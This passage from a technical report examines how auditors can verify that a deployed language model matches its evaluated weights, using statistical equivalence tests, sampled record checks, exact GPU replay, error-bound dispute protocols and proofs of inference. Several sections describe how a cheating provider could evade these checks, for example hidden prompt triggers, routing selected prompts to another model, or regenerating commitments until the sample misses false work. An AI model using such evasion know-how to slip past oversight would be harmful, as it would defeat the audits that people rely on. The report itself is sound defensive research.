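Another method bases the margin on how much the reference varies. *An evaluation roadmap for critical quality attributes from tier 1*, a 2018 paper on testing close copies of biological drugs, sets the margin at f × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the original product and f is a constant. Moonshot AI set its 80% pass line for Kimi K2 vendors in a similar, less formal way. Such a margin protects honest providers from failing because of ordinary noise. However, a noisier model gets a wider margin, even if differences of that size matter for safety.

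Published claims that a compressed model matches its original usually lack a margin. Singh examined 16 such claims from papers, model pages and software documentation, and none gave a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". A margin chosen after seeing the results offers little protection, because whoever chooses it can always make it wide enough to include them.

### How many questions the test needs

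Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, gives a formula for comparing averages that also works approximately for benchmark accuracy. When each system answers its own random set of questions, and there is no true difference, each needs about

n = 2p(1 − p)(z_α + z_{β/2})² / m²

questions. Here p is the accuracy, α the error rate and β the chance of failing to certify a matching system. The z values come from the normal distribution. For α = 5%, z_α is 1.645. For 80% power, β is 20%, and because the observed difference can miss on either side, half of that goes to each side. This gives z_{β/2} = 1.282.

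As an illustration, take an accuracy of 80% and a margin of 2 points:

n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.02² ≈ 6,850 per system.

With this many questions the standard error is 0.68 points. The confidence interval extends 1.12 points to each side, so the system passes if the observed difference is less than 0.88 points, which happens 80% of the time when the true difference is zero.

Giving both systems the same questions is much cheaper. They mostly fail on the same hard questions, so the luck of which questions came up largely cancels. Score each question −1 if only the evaluated system got it right, +1 if only the deployed one did, and 0 if they agree. If there is no overall difference, the variance of this score is simply q, the share of questions on which one system is right and the other wrong. The formula becomes

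n = q(z_α + z_{β/2})² / m².

If the systems disagree on 4% of questions, this gives 0.04 × 8.56 / 0.0004, or about 860 questions.

The 4% is an assumption, but measurements suggest that it is reasonable. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B repeatedly on about 25,000 benchmark questions. Simply rerunning it changed whether the answer was right on 1.3% of questions. That figure rose to 2.4–2.8% when they changed the serving software, the number of GPUs or the GPU type. At 2.8%, the verifier would need about 600 questions to certify the model within 2 points. For an 8-bit version, the figure was 8.7%, with no measurable loss of accuracy, and certifying it within the same margin would take nearly 1,900 questions.

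The disagreement rate can vary widely between benchmarks, and harder benchmarks don't necessarily need more questions. In Singh's collection, compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 14% of questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on 4.8% in the harder GPQA. The formula above gives about 3,000 questions for MMLU and 1,030 for GPQA. Singh's tables give lower numbers, 2,164 and 749, because they use 0.842 in place of 1.282. That value would be right if the difference could fall outside the margin on only one side. With these lower numbers of questions, the test has only about 60% power when there is no true difference.

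Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of questions needed. If the margin stays at 2 points but the deployed system is actually 1 point worse, the true difference is only 1 point below the margin. The test then needs about 20,000 questions per system with separate samples, or 2,500 with shared ones.

Both systems also need the same scoring rules. When Singh rescored the same model outputs with a different program for extracting the final answer, the score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A difference in scoring rules could therefore easily outweigh any effect of a difference in weights.

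### Checking a random sample of records

A verifier can also check individual records, each consisting of a request, its output and whatever information it needs to repeat the computation. If a share p of all records is false and the verifier picks k of them at random, its chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in 1,000 is false, the chance that 3,200 checks find at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96%. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 3,200.

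The formula assumes that records are selected at random and that the check catches every false one it examines. If the check misses half of them, p is effectively halved and the chance of detection falls to about 80%. If the check wrongly flags one honest record in 1,000, an entirely honest provider also has a 96% chance of being flagged at least once. Random checks of single records therefore work best with an exact comparison, or with a second, more careful look at every flagged record.

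Cankaya intends this kind of checking for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that cheats unless it is likely to be caught. The provider reports its computations, and the verifier later chooses which ones to repeat. The provider must commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could serve customers with a cheaper model and run the evaluated one only for the records being checked.

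The provider can do this by publishing a cryptographic hash of all its records before the verifier draws its random sample. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a record. The records should include the batch size and the other conditions that affect rounding, because a provider that could fill these in afterwards could try different values until a wrong output happened to match. The verifier also needs some evidence that the recorded outputs are the ones customers received, which it could get, for example, by comparing them with copies that customers kept.

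### Repeated audits

If a difference test has a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over 12 independent monthly audits of an honest provider is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Running several tests on the same data also raises the chance of a false alarm. Kübler and colleagues combine results from several benchmarks in three ways and report a loss if any of the three tests is significant at the 5% level. This could raise the false positive rate to as much as 15%, although it was lower in their simulations.

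The simplest correction is to divide the allowed error by the number of tests, which gives 0.42% for each of 12 monthly audits. Medical researchers have the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends. *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023) describes several corrections. Pocock's method applies the same stricter threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it, so that with four planned looks the first threshold is twice the last. All of these methods require more data to keep the same power. They also assume a fixed number of looks, whereas audits of a live service may continue indefinitely. A verifier could therefore set a total error allowance for each year.

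Repeating an equivalence test causes the opposite problem, because it raises the chance of certifying a system that differs too much. A provider whose system is exactly at the margin has up to a 5% chance of passing each time. If it can keep requesting new audits and report only the best one, its chance of passing at least once can exceed 50% after 14 attempts. The verifier should therefore count every attempt, including failed ones.

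### Changes that an average hides

Two models can have the same average score and still behave differently. In Singh's collection, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and got 34 right that the original had missed.

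The changes could also all affect one kind of prompt. A margin of 2 points allows a system to fail every question in a category that makes up just under 2% of the test. If a model behaves differently on only one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 860 prompts has an 8% chance of including at least one such prompt. Someone who wanted to hide a change could choose a trigger that no benchmark contains.

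Combining the scores differently can help if the sample includes the affected prompts. One of the tests used by Kübler and colleagues takes the benchmark with the clearest loss and calculates how often chance alone would produce one that clear. For a version of Llama-3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, a loss that chance would produce about 21% of the time. On the test of the clearest loss, the probability was 1.4%. This may be a real loss on one kind of task, though with so many model versions and tests, a false alarm is also possible. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated bug that affected 1% of tokens. For one model, they could not detect the mildest form of the bug from the average score, but they could when they used scores that gave more weight to rare, large deviations.

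The verifier can also test each important category of prompts separately, but this takes many more questions. If a system must pass in all ten categories and each test has 80% power, a perfectly matching system passes all ten only 11% of the time, assuming the results are independent. Raising that chance to about 80% requires 98% power in each category. With a 2-point margin and 4% disagreement, this takes about 1,600 questions per category, or nearly 16,000 in total.

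Some changes are easier to find than this suggests, because fine-tuning tends to affect more than its target. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and then compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with the original model's. Their test detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. But they weren't trying to hide the change. A provider could train the model to keep its old behaviour on ordinary prompts, or leave the weights alone and send selected prompts to another model. In the second case, the genuine model would answer all other prompts, so no test on those prompts could reveal the substitution.

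## Recomputing the result bit for bit

When a provider sends only selected prompts to another model, the answers are still part of its real traffic, so random checks of its records can catch the substitution if the records are complete. If the verifier can recompute the numbers exactly, these checks need no tolerance for numerical differences, because a single differing bit shows that the record is false or incomplete.

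A provider can make exact recomputation possible in two ways. It can change its software so that an answer no longer depends on how many other requests the server is handling, or it can leave the software unchanged and record the conditions of each computation so that the verifier can recreate them.

### Batch-invariant kernels

*God Does Not Play Dice* defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gives the same bits regardless of the batch's size, the other requests in it and the request's position. The definition applies only when the hardware and software stay the same, so a batch-invariant kernel can still give different results on an A100 and an H100.

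In 2025, Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels for the operations that add up many numbers, mainly matrix products, attention and the steps that rescale activations. Its matrix kernel uses the same setting for all batch sizes, and its attention kernel cuts each sum into pieces of a fixed size. Suppose a request has 1,000 earlier tokens. On a quiet server, an ordinary kernel might cut the sum over them into four pieces of 250 to keep more of the chip busy, and on a busy server it might not cut the sum at all. A batch-invariant kernel could cut it after every 256 tokens in both cases and always combine the partial totals in the same order. Different parts of the chip can still work on different pieces.

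The company released the code and showed it running Qwen3-8B deterministically under vLLM (Willison, 2025). Cankaya estimates that these kernels reduce throughput by about 20%, so a provider would need about 25% more chips to serve the same traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the same work, for SGLang, another open-source serving program.

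*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later reported much larger slowdowns. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s, the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Some of the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers, where requests waited in a growing queue, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 20%.

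Xin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to how the software selects kernels. Even if every kernel is batch-invariant, the software may choose a different one when the batch changes, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. The deterministic modes avoid this by using one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent keeps several fast kernels and fixes only the values through which the batch affects the choice (six for the Llama model). It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. It also passed all 26 checks that reran a request in the same or a different batch, while standard SGLang failed nine of them with the Llama model. However, the fixed values have to suit the traffic. On long documents, Qwen3-30B-A3B took up to four times as long with values chosen for chat as with values chosen for those documents.

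The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims even lower overhead in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (April 2026). It wrote batch-invariant kernels for the whole model and calls their overhead "minimal", and "negligible" for attention while the model generates text. The difficulty with attention is keeping the whole chip busy. An H100 has 132 processors. If each handles one request and there are 140 requests, eight are left for a second round, in which 124 processors are idle. For this last round, DeepSeek uses a second kernel that spreads each request over several processors but adds the numbers in the same order as the first kernel. For matrix products, it replaced cuBLAS and mostly gave up split-K. It says other optimisations match or beat split-K in most major scenarios.

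DeepSeek gives no measurements for these claims, although the Detent results make a small overhead plausible. It wanted to find faults more easily and to get identical results in training and in use, reasons that had little to do with audits. Xin and colleagues report a reinforcement learning run in which the serving and training software rounded differently and the model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436. With identical rounding, the same recipe reached 0.843. Providers may therefore adopt batch-invariant kernels for their own benefit.

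### Recording the conditions

A provider that keeps ordinary kernels has to tell the verifier what determined the rounding. Cankaya lists five items:

- The chip type determines how the matrix units group their sums and cut off extra bits, and which built-in approximations the chip uses for functions such as exponentials.
- The exact deployed weights, in their deployed number format, determine the products that go into those sums.
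- The parallel layout, both for reading prompts and for generating text, determines how many partial totals the chips combine, and in what order.
- The software versions, including any custom kernels, determine which kernels run, how they divide their sums, and how functions such as sines and cosines round.
- The batch size at each forward pass determines the shapes of the matrices, and so which kernel the software selects.

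Only the batch size changes while a server is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. If the server reads some prompts and continues other answers in the same pass, the provider must also record which requests were at which stage and how long each one was. With some forms of quantisation, the provider would have to record the whole batch. Xin and colleagues point out that servers can store activations in 8 bits using one scale for the whole batch. A large value in one customer's request can then change the rounding in everyone else's.

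The list covers only the computation up to the logits. To check which tokens the software then chose, the verifier also needs the sampling settings and the seed.

The verifier should use its own copy of the evaluated model's weights, since the provider's copy is what it wants to check. If the provider has disclosed that it quantises the model, the verifier can quantise the evaluated weights in the same way. A match then shows that the deployed copy came from the evaluated one, but an equivalence test is still needed to check whether the quantised model behaves similarly enough to the evaluated model.

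The provider doesn't have to store every activation. Cankaya suggests keeping a hash of a single vector from late in the computation, such as the last layer's output for the final token of a long text, because most of the earlier computation feeds into it. But a hash only shows whether two vectors are identical, so a mismatch could come from a different model or from a forgotten software update.

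With ordinary kernels, the verifier also has to repeat the computation in its original steps, token by token. Reading the finished answer in one pass is faster, but these kernels then group the sums differently, which can change the result. Batch-invariant software can let the verifier use the faster method. With Detent, Xin and colleagues recomputed 512 sampled answers and matched every log-probability exactly.

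*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service whose operator uses one fixed GPU architecture and publishes encrypted, signed records of requests and responses. For a limited time, anyone watching can ask for a response to be recomputed, and the check is whether the two results are identical byte for byte.

### Imitating the chip in software

A verifier that has the same type of chip and software as the provider can rerun the request directly. For verifiers without such chips, Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of the GPU.

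The emulator starts by reproducing the arithmetic of the matrix units. It lines up the unrounded products, cuts off the extra bits as the chip does, adds what remains as integers, and shortens the total to 32 bits. Cankaya took the details for each chip generation from published measurements of the hardware.

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show how outsiders can work out such details. To find the order of addition, they make a few of the 16 products in a sum very large, with signs that cancel, and keep the rest tiny. If the chip adds the large products together first, they cancel to zero and the tiny ones remain in the result. If a tiny product is added before the large ones cancel, it is lost to truncation. Trying every group reveals which products the chip adds together first, and how small groups sit inside larger ones. Using these rules, they reproduced products of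 4,096 × 4,096 matrices exactly on a CPU, for three generations of NVIDIA chips. Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, but it independently supports this part of the emulator.

For exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, Cankaya ran the GPU's built-in instructions on every possible input and saved the answers. The table for exponentials covers all 32-bit inputs and takes up 4 GB. Once the tables exist, the verifier no longer needs the GPU.

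The emulator also has to match the kernel the GPU would have used. cuBLAS is proprietary, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how it selects kernels. But the library can report which kernel it would select for a given matrix shape, so he catalogued the kernel for each shape the model might need. This takes minutes and has to be done once for each chip type. A catalogue of hundreds of thousands of shapes takes up only megabytes, and each kernel in it follows one of four patterns of addition.

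Attention was the hardest part. FlashAttention-2, the program that the emulator imitates, goes through the earlier tokens in blocks. It keeps the highest score so far, m, and a running total ℓ of the exponentials it needs to turn scores into proportions. When a new block raises the highest score from m_old to m_new, the program updates the total:

ℓ ← ℓ × 2^(m_old − m_new) + Σⱼ 2^(sⱼ − m_new),

where the sⱼ are the scores in the new block. If the highest score rises from 3 to 5, for example, the program divides the old total by four before adding the new terms. To get the same bits, the emulator has to use the same blocks in the same order. It also has to copy the way the compiler merges the multiplication with the first addition, which saves a rounding.

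### What the tests covered

Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For the feed-forward block, the emulator matched every intermediate value on four chips, the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For attention, all of the roughly 71 million values matched on an A100 for a 4,000-token text. A pass through all 36 layers also matched, but the paper reports this only for the A100.

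The emulator matched all four chips when they ran kernels from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library. Models usually run on cuBLAS, which can give different results. On the L40, with a 256-token text, the two libraries gave different values for 71% of the entries in one matrix product, though usually only in the last bit or two. With the catalogue, the emulator also matched cuBLAS on the A100 and L40S. On the H100 it matched at 250 tokens and above, but at 100 tokens about 38% of the values from one matrix product differed. At that length, cuBLAS used a kernel from nvjet, a proprietary family whose order of addition Cankaya had not worked out.

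The number of values in these tests corresponds to processing one text at a time, in a single pass. The tests therefore don't show that the emulator can reproduce text generation when many requests are batched together, or when a large model is split across several chips. Repeated runs on real GPUs support the claim that those computations are repeatable, but the emulator has yet to reproduce them.

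### How many processors a verifier needs

Cankaya estimates the cost of recomputing a random sample, using the common approximation that a forward pass takes two operations per active parameter per token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 3,200 sampled requests of 6,000 tokens each, this gives

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Spread over a day, that is about 44 trillion operations per second. A large AMD server processor can do about 27 trillion at its peak. If it sustains 60% of that, the verifier needs about three processors. Cankaya expects that imitating the GPU's order of addition will multiply this number by at least ten, so 30 or more is a more realistic figure. The number depends on the size of the sample, so it doesn't grow with the provider's traffic.

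The estimate for a much heavier audit, with 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens, is about 275 processors before the extra work of emulation. This figure seems to assume that the processors run at their peak. At 60% of peak it would be about 460, and multiplying by ten for emulation gives 4,600. The factor of ten is a guess, since the emulator is an unoptimised prototype. The approximation also leaves out part of the computation needed for attention, which grows quickly with long texts. The main text's range of "tens to hundreds" of processors therefore looks right for the smaller audit but too low for the larger one.

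### Computations that cannot yet be replayed exactly

Atomic additions still prevent exact replay, so the provider has to replace any kernel that uses them. DeepSeek had this problem with one small matrix product that needed split-K. It solved the problem by writing each partial total to its own place in memory and then adding the totals in a fixed order, as *DeepSeek-V4* describes.

The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, the design that most leading models now use. Cankaya inspected the code for Qwen3's experts and concluded that they need no new kinds of arithmetic. The router uses a matrix product, exponentials and a sort, and each expert is an ordinary feed-forward block. An extension therefore looks feasible, but someone still has to build and test it.

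Chips from other companies need their own rules and tables. Researchers have measured how AMD's matrix units add numbers, but Cankaya's tests cover only NVIDIA chips, so they are little help in checking a provider that uses Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Analog chips are harder because they add physical currents, which fluctuate from one reading to the next, leaving no fixed sequence of rounding steps to imitate.

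### Does the provider have to freeze its software?

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes exact replay as part of a system for checking data centres under an agreement between rival states. A commenter objected that this requires much more than it seems to, because every component has to be reproducible, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler and every custom kernel. Any software update can break the match, so the provider would have to freeze everything or keep revalidating it. Honest providers would bear this burden too, which would give them a reason to move their serious work to unmonitored machines.

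Cankaya replied that inference software usually repeats its results exactly under fixed conditions, and that the verifier mainly needs to know the order of addition. He added that, at least with cuBLAS, revealing that order gives away almost no trade secrets. The reader accepted the point for inference but not for training, where each step builds on the previous one and it is harder to check random samples with little computation.

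The reply seems right that providers don't have to freeze their software. A provider can update whenever it likes, as long as each record names the version that produced it. The verifier then recomputes only the sampled requests, using the old version for old records. But the verifier still has to keep every old version working, and anyone who relies on the emulator has to extend it whenever providers adopt new kernels. FlashAttention-3, the successor to the attention program in the emulator, has 18,472 possible configurations on an H100, by Xin and colleagues' count.

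Poor record-keeping could also cause many false alarms. If 1% of a provider's requests ran on servers with an unrecorded update that changed the rounding, about 32 of 3,200 sampled records would fail even though every server had the right weights. The parties would need an agreed way to investigate such failures before treating them as evidence of cheating.

### What an exact match proves

When a late activation vector matches in every bit, the recorded output almost certainly came from the evaluated weights, run either in the stated configuration or in one that happens to give the same numbers. In Cankaya's tests, an H100 and an H200 gave the same results, as did some neighbouring batch sizes, so a match can leave parts of the record unconfirmed. If the provider uses batch-invariant kernels, the verifier cannot infer the batch size from the results at all. This hardly matters to a customer,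 but under an international agreement the verifier may want to know whether hidden requests were running in the same batch. Cankaya notes that such an agreement could therefore require kernels that are not batch-invariant.

A match in text is weaker evidence than a match in activations, since a slightly altered model often chooses the same tokens. Even a match in activations is evidence only about the weights that the request used. In a mixture-of-experts model, experts that received none of the request's tokens don't affect the result. In any language model, the input vectors for tokens that don't appear in the text don't affect it either. Someone who altered only the vector for one rare token would pass the check on every request without that token.

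A match for one request also doesn't prove anything about the others. Checking a random sample can put a limit on the share of false records, but it can't reveal requests that the provider never recorded.

Exact replay also reproduces bugs. If a verifier reran a request under the same conditions with the software behind Anthropic's faulty token search, it should get the same wrong token and report a match. The match would correctly confirm the configuration, but the bug may never have appeared in an evaluation run on other chips or with other software.

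## Error bounds for each operation, and the disputes and proofs built on them

A verifier without the provider's type of chip or an emulator for it can't expect to reproduce the provider's results bit for bit, but it can calculate how far apart two honest results could be. If every operation in the provider's computation stays within its allowed rounding error, the verifier can accept the output without knowing which kernels or batch sizes the provider used.

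### The largest possible error in a sum

When a chip that follows IEEE 754 adds two numbers, the result is the exact sum multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ lies between −u and u. The limit u depends only on the number format. In FP32 it is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006.

Adding n terms takes n − 1 additions, so each term picks up at most n − 1 factors of the form 1 + δ. A product of k such factors differs from 1 by at most

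γ_k = ku / (1 − ku),

as long as ku is less than 1. Adding up the largest possible error for each term gives the standard bound. If s is the exact sum and ŝ the computed one, then

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ_{n−1} × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

This holds for any order of addition, because no order can put a term through more than n − 1 additions.

In the earlier example of adding 1000, 4 and 4 with three significant digits, the result was either 1000 or 1010. Rounding to three digits changes a number by at most 0.5%, so u is 0.005 and γ₂ is about 0.0101. Multiplying γ₂ by the exact sum, 1008, gives an allowed error of about 10.2. The two results are off by 8 and 2, so both pass. A result of 1020 would be off by 12 and would fail.

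The bound assumes all the rounding errors are in the same direction, which makes it very loose for long sums. For 4,097 FP32 terms with an average size of 1, it allows an error of about 1. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses a probabilistic bound. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, the total error is at most about 4u√k times the sum of the absolute values, with at least 99.93% probability. For the same 4,097 terms, this allows an error of 0.06.

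### Limits for single operations

A network applies thousands of operations in sequence, and most of them receive inputs that already contain errors. To bound the error of the final output, the verifier would have to assume that every earlier error has its worst possible effect at every later step. If this worst-case error doubled at each layer, it would grow by a factor of about 69 billion over 36 layers. An initial error of 10⁻⁷ would then give a bound of almost 7,000, which is so loose that the verifier would have to accept practically any output.

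Real errors grow much less. When Yao and colleagues ran the same models on different GPUs, typical differences were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, with some spikes but no steady growth from the first operation to the last. They therefore check an operation using inputs that both sides have already agreed on, rather than carrying bounds over from earlier operations, so only errors made inside that operation count. Softmax, for instance, which turns scores into proportions, consists of a subtraction, exponentials, a sum and a division, and its bound covers only the error that builds up over these steps.

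Even these bounds are loose for language models. In Qwen3-8B, the bounds were mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², while the measured differences between GPUs were mostly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Overall, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds for Qwen3-8B and for BERT-large, an older language model. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the bounds and the measured errors were both around 10⁻⁵.

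Yao and colleagues therefore add a second set of limits based on measurements. They run a model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, and compare each operation's outputs entry by entry for every pair of GPUs. For each comparison, they record percentiles of the absolute and relative differences, from the 1st to the 100th. They take the highest value for each percentile and multiply it by three as a safety margin.

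The result is a profile of allowed differences for each operation. It might require half of the entries to differ by at most 10⁻⁶ and 99% by at most 10⁻⁵. This is stricter than a single maximum, because a dishonest provider can't change every entry by the largest allowed amount.

### Narrowing a dispute down to one operation

These limits are part of a protocol that Yao and colleagues called NAO in October 2025 and have since renamed TAO. The model's owner first commits to the weights by hashing each block of them, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the provider later prove that a block belongs to the model by revealing only a few hashes. The owner does the same for the graph, which lists the operations and how they connect, and publishes both roots along with the measured limits.

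For each request, the provider runs the model normally and publishes a hash that covers both roots, the input, the output, and details such as the chip type and kernel versions. If nobody objects within a set time, the result becomes final.

To check the result, a verifier reruns the request on its own hardware. If its output differs from the provider's by more than the measured limits, it opens a dispute. The provider then splits the list of operations into two or more consecutive parts and commits to the values entering and leaving each one. The verifier recomputes the parts and picks the first one where its output differs from the provider's by more than the limits. In doing so, it accepts all the earlier parts and the values entering the part it picked. The provider then splits that part, and they repeat the process until only one operation is left.

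The tested models had between 1,000 and 5,000 operations. Halving the disputed section each round took 11 to 13 rounds, while splitting it into twelve parts took about three. With halving, the verifier did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation per dispute as running the whole model once.

At the end, both sides agree on the operation and its inputs and disagree only about its output. If any entry of the provider's output lies outside the theoretical bound, the provider loses. This test doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. If every entry lies inside the bound, a committee reruns the operation, compares the output with the stricter measured limits and votes. The committee needs much less computing power than the verifier, but most of its members must be honest.

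A coordinator keeps the records and enforces deadlines. In the prototype, the coordinator was a program on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, but an official body could do the same job.

TAO relies on penalties, because nobody checks most results. Both sides pay a deposit and the loser forfeits part of it. To deter a provider from using a cheaper model, the penalty S has to satisfy

S > (C − C′) / (d − ε),

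where C − C′ is the money saved per request, d is the chance of being caught and ε is the rate at which honest providers lose disputes. If the cheaper model saves 1 cent per request, the chance of being caught is 5% and honest providers never lose, the penalty has to exceed 20 cents. This may not deter a provider that changes the model for reasons other than money.

### How TAO performed, and what FP32 leaves untested

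Yao and colleagues tested TAO on ResNet-152, BERT-large, Qwen3-8B and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5, using RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100 GPUs. They ran 1,000 honest requests for each model except Stable Diffusion, and none led to a dispute, though a true false alarm rate of up to about 0.3% would be compatible with this result.

They also simulated a provider that alters intermediate values to change the model's prediction while staying within the limits. Under the measured limits, it never succeeded in 1,250 attempts per model, even when they made the limits three times looser. Under the probabilistic bound, it succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B and never on the other two models. Under the worst-case bound, it succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts on Qwen3-8B and 58.6% on BERT-large. These figures depend on the attack, so a better one might get past the measured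 limits as well.

Each attack on a language model targeted a single next token. In a longer answer, GPUs running the correct model will sometimes produce different tokens because two are nearly tied. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a rule for choosing between nearly tied tokens, but they don't test one. Such a rule needs a cutoff for what counts as a near-tie, and rounding could also push a pair across it.

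All the tests used FP32 arithmetic, with faster, less precise modes switched off. Qwen3-8B took 0.3% longer with the deterministic settings that TAO uses than without them. This figure excludes the overhead of FP32 itself. Providers usually serve language models in 16 bits or fewer, so switching to FP32 would at least double the memory needed for the weights.

It is unclear how well TAO would work in BF16. Rounding a value to BF16 can change it by up to 2⁻⁸, or 0.4%, which is 65,536 times the limit for FP32. Differences between chips running the same model would be much larger, so the measured limits might be too loose to exclude quantisation or deliberate changes. The theoretical bounds would also have to be derived again, because they assume rounding to the nearest number, whereas NVIDIA's matrix units cut off extra bits. A provider could declare a 16-bit format and measure new limits for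 it, as it would have to for a new chip or kernel, but Yao and colleagues report no such test.

### Why a cryptographic proof needs an exact computation

To open a dispute in TAO, a verifier needs the weights and enough hardware to run the model. A cryptographic proof of inference could remove both requirements. The provider attaches the proof to its answer, and anyone can check the proof against a published commitment to the weights.

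Such proofs rely on random checks that take much less work than repeating the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a simple one for matrix products. To check a provider's claim that Y = WX, the verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether Yr = W(Xr), which only requires multiplying matrices by vectors. If even one entry of Y is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ. The verifier still needs the matrices for this check, but full proof systems remove that need by combining related checks with commitments.

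These proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. This arithmetic has no natural notion of "nearly equal", so a result that is off by one rounding step fails just like a completely wrong one. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that ordinary floating-point inference doesn't meet this requirement for exact results, because the same input can give different results. A proof system can either replace the model with an exactly defined integer version or use additional equations to prove that each result lies within an allowed range.

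The other obstacle has been the time it takes to generate a proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with up to 13 billion parameters.

Two newer systems use an integer version of the model. In Sable, the provider serves this version and proves every step. In Lim and Yong's system, the provider proves only a random sample of its layers. In a third newer system, Song's FlashProve-Next, the provider keeps its normal floating-point software and proves that a random sample of operations stays within rounding limits.

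| System | Test | Time to make the proof | Proof size | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg's Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens, every layer | 92.5 s on one GPU | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| Lim and Yong's sampled proofs | Llama-2-70B, 5 of 163 pieces | 1,259 s on a CPU server | 4.34 MiB | 46.3 s |
| Song's FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 153 samples | 450.2 s on one GPU | 8 MiB | 0.01 s |

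### Sable: proving every step of an integer model

Sable defines every rounding step, softmax and random choice of a token as an integer calculation. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, so the type of chip and the batch size no longer affect the result. Each proof covers a whole reply, including sampling from an agreed seed and where the model stops.

Calculating modulo a prime could allow false results to pass verification. For example, 15 and 1 leave the same remainder when divided by 7, so a provider working modulo 7 could claim that 3 × 5 = 1. Sable prevents this by using a prime close to 2³¹ and limiting the size of all intermediate values.

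Making a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with the integer model. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token.

An accepted proof does not show that the integer model behaves like the 16-bit model it came from. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two had the same most likely token at only 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. If these matches were independent, a 20-token answer would be identical about 5% of the time, so a provider could not serve the 16-bit model and prove its answers with the integer one. For two Qwen3 models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Neither benchmark measures safety, so the simplest solution would be to run the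 safety evaluation on the integer model.

Sable is also unsuitable for closed models, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, hides the weights. It proves the computations of an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. However, it works on windows of 1,024 tokens, checks only one token per proof by default, and does not check sampling.

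### Sampled layers of a 70-billion-parameter model

Lim and Yong divide the model into pieces, roughly two per layer. The provider commits to the values at every boundary between pieces before it learns which pieces it will have to prove. It always has to prove the first and last pieces, which contain the prompt and the answer. For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong proved three of the 161 other pieces.

If b of M pieces are false and the verifier picks s at random, the chance of picking at least one false piece is

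1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s pieces from M. With one false piece out of 161 and three picks, this is 3/161, or 1.9%. A provider that skipped about half of the layers to save money, making 80 pieces false, would be much easier to catch, with a probability of 87.5%. But a provider that only wants to change the answer may need very few false pieces. Against a single false piece, it takes 160 separate audits to reach a 95% chance of detection.

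The sampling also has to be outside the provider's control. If the random choice depends only on the provider's commitments, the provider can keep making new commitments until the sample misses the false pieces. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. The verifier can prevent this by supplying a random number after the provider has committed, but the performance tests ran without this step. They also used cryptographic test parameters, which might allow whoever generated them to forge proofs.

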